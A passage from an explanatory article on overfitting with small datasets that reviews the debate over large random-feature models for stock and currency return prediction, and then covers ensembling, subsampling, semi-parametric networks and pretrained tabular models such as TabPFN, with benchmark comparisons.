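Fallahgoul used a minimax bound to estimate how many observations any method would need to learn reliably. The bound gives the lowest error that any method can guarantee over a class of possible true relations. With 12,000 features and a signal that explains 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in monthly returns, it rules out reliable learning from less than 25 to 30 years of data, and the training windows covered one year.

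A much simpler calculation gives a data requirement of similar scale. In a regression with one predictor that explains 2 per cent of the variation, the t-statistic is about √(0.02n) for n months. It is 0.5 at 12 months and takes about 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to reach the conventional threshold of 2. So the weak signal is most of the problem. Fallahgoul finds that even models with few features would need decades of data.

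A minimax bound describes the worst case. It rules out a guarantee of success, but a method may still succeed if it happens to suit the market. If the true relation lies along the few directions in which the features vary most, a method that favours those directions can learn it from fewer examples, as in Bartlett's condition for benign overfitting.

### The reply

Kelly and Malamud responded to the critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), stating in the abstract that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They separate nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity, which also depends on the data and on shrinkage. Performance rises with nominal complexity if the data have properties they call concentration and alignment, which concern how strong the signal is and how it is arranged among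 the predictors. This answers the argument based on counting 12,000 coefficients, but it does not by itself show that a 12-month window contains enough signal.

They also ran a placebo test, giving the model artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones but had constant volatility. The model no longer performed well, which suggests that the real predictors matter. Nagel argues that they matter only because their volatility sets the size of the bets, and the placebo had removed the changes in volatility. His own test kept those changes, and the performance remained good.

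Kelly and Malamud also dispute his description of the rule, arguing that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe the model more accurately. One of these strategies ignores past returns and holds more of the market when the predictors are less volatile. In both accounts, a short formula comes close to describing the model.

Kelly and Malamud have since argued, with Chen, that poor forecasts can hide real predictability. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), they estimate how much error a method adds by overfitting and use it to correct the measured R². Bryzgalova (2026), in a discussion of the paper under the same title, gives the result in one line: the best achievable R² is at least

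(R² + L)/(1 + L),

where R² is the model's out-of-sample value and L its loss from overfitting. If R² is −0.05 and L is 0.08, at least 2.8 per cent of the variation is predictable in principle. An investor still has no way to make that forecast. The bound is compatible with Nagel's ceiling, since a signal can exist that 12 months of data cannot reveal.

### A second descent with nothing to learn

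The choice of benchmark can decide whether a model seems to have learned anything. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, repeated the experiment with the same predictors but added an intercept, a constant term that the original regression left out. With an intercept, a model with no useful features forecasts the average of the past 12 returns, and they used that average as the benchmark.

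Test error showed a clear double descent, with a peak at 12 features. But even the model with 12,000 features and no penalty had a squared error 1 to 2 per cent above that of the plain average. When the penalty was chosen by validation within each window, the selected value in nearly half the months was the largest available, a billion, which shrinks every coefficient to almost zero.

The fitted-noise term from the second section explains how error can fall when there is no signal. For 12 months and independent features, the term is 6σ² at 15 features and 0.001σ² at 12,000. The model improves with size because its forecasts get closer to the average return.

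The annual Sharpe ratios of the strategies were:

| Period | Holding the market | Past 12-month average | 12,000 random features, no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The average of the past 12 returns is itself an equal-weighted momentum rule, and it stopped working at the same time as the large model. Guo and colleagues also ran a test on the whole period, replacing the features in each window with features from other dates chosen at random. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

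*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, applies the method to exchange rates. The June 2026 version covers eight currencies against the dollar, two sets of economic predictors and windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, again with 12,000 features. In the shortest windows, the large model had up to 97 per cent lower squared error than ordinary least squares on the same predictors. With so few observations, least squares is probably near its own threshold, where almost any penalised model would beat it.

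The harder benchmark is a forecast that the exchange rate will not change. The large model beat it significantly for three currencies with one set of predictors and for one currency with the other. Its R², averaged over the eight currencies, was not above zero at any penalty. Kılıç's estimate of the signal per feature is indistinguishable from zero, which implies that the best penalty is at least a trillion times the one for stocks.

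With 120-month windows and one set of predictors, the trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio close to 0.40, but its returns were no longer significant once he added an intercept to the regression. Without an intercept, the regression had used its features to reproduce each currency's average drift.

### Finding the rule

Low error past the threshold is real, despite these results. A momentum rule made money until the 1970s, and so did a model that amounts to one. How the model will do when conditions change depends on the rule it follows, not on how many parameters it has.

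In minimum-norm or ridge regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, and the weights are easy to find. If one training output is set to 1 and all the others to 0, the refitted model's prediction for a new input is the weight on that training example, so 12 refits give all 12 weights. One can then check whether the largest weights fall on examples that resemble the new input in a relevant way, or merely on those from the latest month, the same hospital or the same batch of measurements. For a fully trained network the weights are only approximate, because its features change with the outputs, but retraining with the same seed and one output slightly changed gives a rough estimate.

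Nagel's reversal test also works on other small datasets. A researcher changes the training outputs to reverse the true relation, retrains the model, and checks whether its predictions reverse too. If they don't, the original success came from the rule and owed little to the twelve or hundred training examples.

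## What does reduce overfitting when data are few

With a hundred examples, a modeller can lower test error by averaging several fitted models, fixing part of the relation between inputs and outputs in advance, or using information from other data. These methods depend less on held-out examples than a tuned ridge penalty does.

### Averaging keeps the bias and cuts the variance

Suppose we train K networks in the same way and average their predictions for a new input. Each prediction has the same expected value, so the average has it too, and the bias does not change. If each prediction has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

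v [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

If each network's prediction has variance v and any two predictions have correlation ρ, averaging ten networks cuts the variance to 0.37v when ρ = 0.3, but only to 0.91v when ρ = 0.9. However many networks we average, the variance stays above ρv.

When the networks share one training set and differ only in their seeds, ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from sampling the training set. Averaging the networks therefore removes the seed variance that Neal and co-authors measured but leaves the sampling variance unchanged.

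Minimum-norm regression that starts from zero has no seed variance, so repeating it gives the same fit every time. The fits differ if each one uses a random subset of the examples. The table does this for the earlier regression with 40 features, using 38 examples, where the ordinary fit is close to its peak:

| Method | Excess risk |
| --- | --- |
| One fit to all 38 examples | 38.2 |
| One fit to a random 24 examples | 3.20 |
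| Average of many fits, each to a random 24 | 1.64 |
| Best ridge penalty, all 38 examples | 1.64 |

A model fit to 24 examples is further from the interpolation threshold than one fit to all 38, so it has lower risk despite using less data. Averaging many such fits, each to a different subset, makes use of all the examples and halves the remaining risk.

*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* explains the match with ridge regression by proving that, in large samples, an average of this kind is equivalent to a ridge penalty. For independent features with variance 1 and subsets of k examples, with k below p, the penalty is (p/k − 1)(n − k). Here that is 9.3, close to the best penalty of 10. The modeller still has to choose k, but the choice need not be exact, since any k from 12 to 30 gives an excess risk below 2.3.

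### Large networks on 116 small tables

Random forests are accurate because they average many different trees. Wyner, Olson and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, argued that a large neural network contains a similar average. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units on 116 classification datasets from the public UCI repository. The median dataset had 601 training examples, so a network trained on it had about 155 weights per example.

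They used the same settings for every table. Without dropout, the networks typically fitted every training label within a few dozen epochs, yet they averaged only 2.4 percentage points lower accuracy than random forests on held-out examples. The forests were more accurate on 72 of the 116 tables. Dropout with a keep-probability of 0.85 narrowed the gap to 1.5 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

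To find the average inside a network, they used the fact that its output is a weighted sum of the 100 units in the last hidden layer, passed through a function that turns it into a probability. They split each weight into several parts, which gives several smaller sums, or sub-networks, that add up to the original. They then searched for a split in which every sub-network used at most half the units and still classified every training example correctly.

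In a simulated task with 400 noisy points, they found eight such sub-networks. Each was right on 79 to 82 per cent of new points, and the whole network on 85 per cent. The sub-networks' errors had an average correlation of 0.6, so adding the outputs cancelled some of the errors. The example is weaker than these figures suggest, because under the stated probabilities, always predicting the more common class would already be right about 79 per cent of the time.

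One anonymous reviewer of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* thought the comparison with random forests was strained, because a forest weights its trees equally, while the sub-networks' weights are learned from the training data. The reviewer also noted that the networks were statistically worse than the forests. On one dataset of credit applications, the best sub-network was about 6 per cent more accurate than the full network.

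The results on the 116 tables are still good evidence that a huge, untuned network does not necessarily fail badly when trained on a few hundred noisy examples. The explanation is less certain, but people can train several networks and average them without it.

### Averaging at the peak

Averaging the predictions of several networks should help most near the interpolation threshold, where variance is highest. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with five-layer convolutional networks of many widths. They compared single networks, trained as usual, with an average over networks sampled by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step and pulls the weights towards a distribution chosen beforehand. The network therefore keeps moving among weight settings that fit reasonably well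 instead of settling on one. They averaged the predicted probabilities from eight runs, with ten snapshots from each.

When 20 per cent of the labels were random, the test loss of the single networks rose to a sharp peak as width grew, but the test loss of the average had no pronounced peak.

They then made every label random, so there was nothing to learn. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. At a width of 14, the single networks were confidently wrong. Their average loss was 8.659, which corresponds to giving the recorded class a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The sampled average had a loss of 2.303, matching the best possible prediction.

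Besides averaging, the two methods differed in the added noise and the pull on the weights, which probably also kept each sampled network from fitting the labels. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinary networks instead, the peak with fully random labels shrank but remained. A rough calculation shows why. If 16 networks each confidently picked one of ten classes at random, none of them would pick the recorded class for 0.9¹⁶, or 19 per cent, of images, and each of those images would add a large loss. With 64 networks the share would be 0.1 per cent. With 20 per cent random labels, averaging 32 ordinary networks was enough to remove the peak in the error rate.

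These experiments used 50,000 images, but the calculation for regression suggests that averaging also works with 38 examples. Small networks train quickly, so fitting 32 of them takes little time.

Averaging also eases the shortage of validation data. Someone with 100 examples can keep the five networks from a five-part cross-validation and average their predictions. Each example then helps train four of the five networks, and averaging cancels some of the luck in when each network stopped training. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 methods on 142 tables, used this scheme for its conventional models. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, it repeated the five-part split five times, which consistently gave better test results than a single eight-part split.

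### Fixing the form of the equation

Averaging cannot supply knowledge that the data lack, but a researcher sometimes has some. Suppose we want to predict a shop's sales y from its advertising t and from traits x, such as its size and location. A fully nonparametric network would simply take both t and x as inputs. In a semi-parametric model, the researcher fixes the form of the equation, for example

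y = α(x) + β(x)t + noise,

and the network supplies only the coefficients α(x) and β(x).

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, build the equation into the network:

1. The hidden layers receive the traits x but not the advertising t.
2. They feed a "parameter layer", whose outputs are α(x) and β(x).
3. A final step with no weights of its own computes α(x) + β(x)t.
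4. Training compares the result with the recorded sales and adjusts the hidden layers.

Nobody observes α or β directly, so the network learns them from the prediction error. Training adjusts α in proportion to the error and β in proportion to the error times t. β(x) is still the effect of one more unit of advertising on a shop with traits x. Farrell and co-authors prove finite-sample bounds on the error of the estimated coefficient functions. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) uses the same design to model which product a consumer chooses. The coefficients in that model depend only on recorded traits, so two people with the same traits get the same coefficients even if their tastes differ.

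A simple version shows what the fixed form gains. Suppose there are five types of shop and ten levels of advertising, and the examples are spread evenly over the 50 combinations. The most flexible model estimates a separate average for each combination. The semi-parametric model fits a straight line for each type, which takes ten coefficients. From the formula σ²p/n, the excess risk of the flexible model is 50σ²/n and that of the lines is 10σ²/n. If the true relation is curved, the lines also have a squared bias, which the last column sets at 0.1σ²:

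| Examples | Separate averages | Lines, form right | Lines, form wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.500σ² | 0.100σ² | 0.200σ² |
| 400 | 0.125σ² | 0.025σ² | 0.125σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.050σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.110σ² |

With 100 examples, even the model with the wrong form has less than half the risk of the flexible model. Their risks are equal at 400 examples, and beyond that the model with the wrong form has the higher risk. A network would do better than separate averages because it smooths over neighbouring levels of advertising, so in practice the model with the wrong form would lose its advantage with fewer examples.

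Assuming the wrong functional form can distort a model's interpretation more than its predictions. Suppose sales in every shop follow 20t − t², where t is advertising spending, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Small shops spend around 2 units and large shops around 6. The best straight line has a slope of about 16 for the small shops and 8 for the large ones. A network that supplies these slopes will make advertising look twice as effective in small shops, although all the shops respond in the same way. If a large shop then cut its spending to 2 units, the model would underestimate the lost sales by about a third.

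A model with a fixed part can still use a large network for the flexible part. In simulations, *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (2025) used a network with five layers of 1,000 units inside a semi-parametric model. This network beat splines, local linear fits and a tuned network with fewer weights than examples. These methods all estimated the flexible part, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of the fixed part. For semi-parametric models trained with a penalty, *Semiparametric panel data models using neural networks* (2017) recommends leaving a coefficient out of the penalty if the researcher wants an unbiased estimate of it.

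Researchers can check the equation's form by fitting a fully nonparametric network to the same data. If the network's held-out error is clearly lower, the equation is probably missing something. With 20 held-out examples, however, the comparison will detect only large differences. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that the theory itself may need revising if making the coefficients increasingly flexible barely improves the predictions.

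### Learning from other datasets

The knowledge can also come from data on other problems. For images and text, modellers often take a network already trained on millions of other examples, keep its features and refit only the last layer. That turns the task into a linear regression on, say, 512 fixed features. With 100 examples and one output, the regression is well past its interpolation threshold. With about 500 examples it would be at the peak in test error, so it still needs a penalty on its weights.

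Tables of numbers have no shared features of this kind, since one table may hold blood tests and the next house prices. TabPFN, a model from the company Prior Labs, learns instead how to make predictions from a small table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the training of the latest version, which repeats these steps:

1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each variable from its causes with some random function and noise, and picks some variables as inputs and one as the output.
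2. It hides the output in some of the rows.
3. TabPFN, a Transformer, receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outputs.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve those predictions.

A user then gives TabPFN a real table together with the new cases to predict. The weights do not change, so the user has no stopping time, dropout rate or network width to choose.

A simple, solvable case shows why this limits overfitting. Suppose every invented table came from the earlier regression with 40 features, but each table had its own random Gaussian coefficients. The prediction with the lowest average squared error over all such tables is ridge regression with the best penalty. A large enough network trained for long enough would learn to imitate it. Its error would not peak near 40 examples, and the user would not need to choose a penalty. TabPFN's invented tables are far more varied,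 but the same principle applies.

The advantage depends on how well the invented tables resemble the real one. TabPFN-2.5, for example, did badly on relations with rapid oscillations, so Prior Labs changed how its program invents tables.

### Results on small tables in 2026

Before these models, the strongest case for neural networks on tables came from careful regularisation. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Lindauer and colleagues (2021) chose the best combination from 13 regularisers for each of 40 tables. Plain networks regularised this way beat boosted trees, long the standard method. But searching over so many settings requires reliable validation scores, which a hundred examples cannot provide.

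*Beyond IID* includes the newer plain networks RealMLP and TabM, as well as boosted trees and random forests. It tried up to 25 settings of each and averaged the best ones. On tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows, the pretrained models did best without tuning. Across all 142 tables, which have up to a million rows, pretrained models were significantly better than every other method on half and matched the best of the others on another fifth. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, although they also report where the company's models lose.

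An even smaller test comes from Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, which presents a rival pretrained model. They cut 220 tables down to 16 examples each and ranked nine methods. The table gives the average rank of eight of them (lower is better):

| Method | Classification | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (pretrained) | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 4.11 | 5.02 |
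| Extremely randomised trees | 4.49 | 5.52 |
| Random forest | 4.91 | 6.22 |
| RealMLP (network) | 6.00 | 5.21 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 6.57 | 7.45 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 6.76 | 8.61 |
| TabM (network) | 6.96 | 7.13 |

TabICLv2 did well although it had not been trained on any table with fewer than 300 training examples. The two forests came next in classification. The boosted trees and the networks relied on early stopping, and each fit had only four examples for deciding when to stop, which is probably part of the reason they ranked lower. In this test too, averaging the four fits worked better than refitting one model to all 16 examples.

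Language models can use a different kind of prior knowledge because they can read the column names. Qu and colleagues gave nine tables as text to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. With eight examples, its average accuracy was 53.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for TabICLv2. With 64 examples, TabICLv2 was more accurate, at 65.9 per cent compared with 60.6 per cent for Claude.

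It is natural to expect overfitting in tables with far more columns than rows, such as gene measurements. Prior Labs tested models on six such tables, with 102 to 322 rows and 1,117 to 22,215 columns. TabPFN-3 scored best, but only when it averaged 32 predictions. Each prediction uses at most 200 columns by default, so averaging also lets the model use more of the table's columns.

TabPFN's lead over trees is smaller or reversed in some other comparisons. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), which tested 13 mostly biomedical tables, standard TabPFN beat CatBoost on seven, lost on five and tied on one. It beat a plain network on nine and lost on two. The network was erratic, scoring 0.64 on one table where every tree method scored at least 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) puts TabPFN-3 slightly ahead of boosted trees on tables about diabetes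 and heart disease, by less than the margin of error. On two collections of hospital records it clearly trailed them, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 for XGBoost on one.

Sample size may explain some of the variation. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 improved on CatBoost by 4.4 per cent on a table of 1,225 loans and by 0.2 per cent on one of 80,000. The trend is not consistent, since the largest gain, 5.9 per cent, came on a table with 100,000 rows.

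Pretrained models also lose their advantage on grouped data, where the new cases come from groups absent from the training set, such as another hospital. In *Beyond IID*, only grouping and having more than 100,000 training rows clearly predicted a worse rank for these models. Grouping is common in small scientific datasets. If a hundred measurements come from ten patients, and the model has to work for an eleventh, the data contain only ten independent cases. A random split would put measurements from the same patient in both the training and the validation data, so the validation error would underestimate the error on new patients, whichever method is used.
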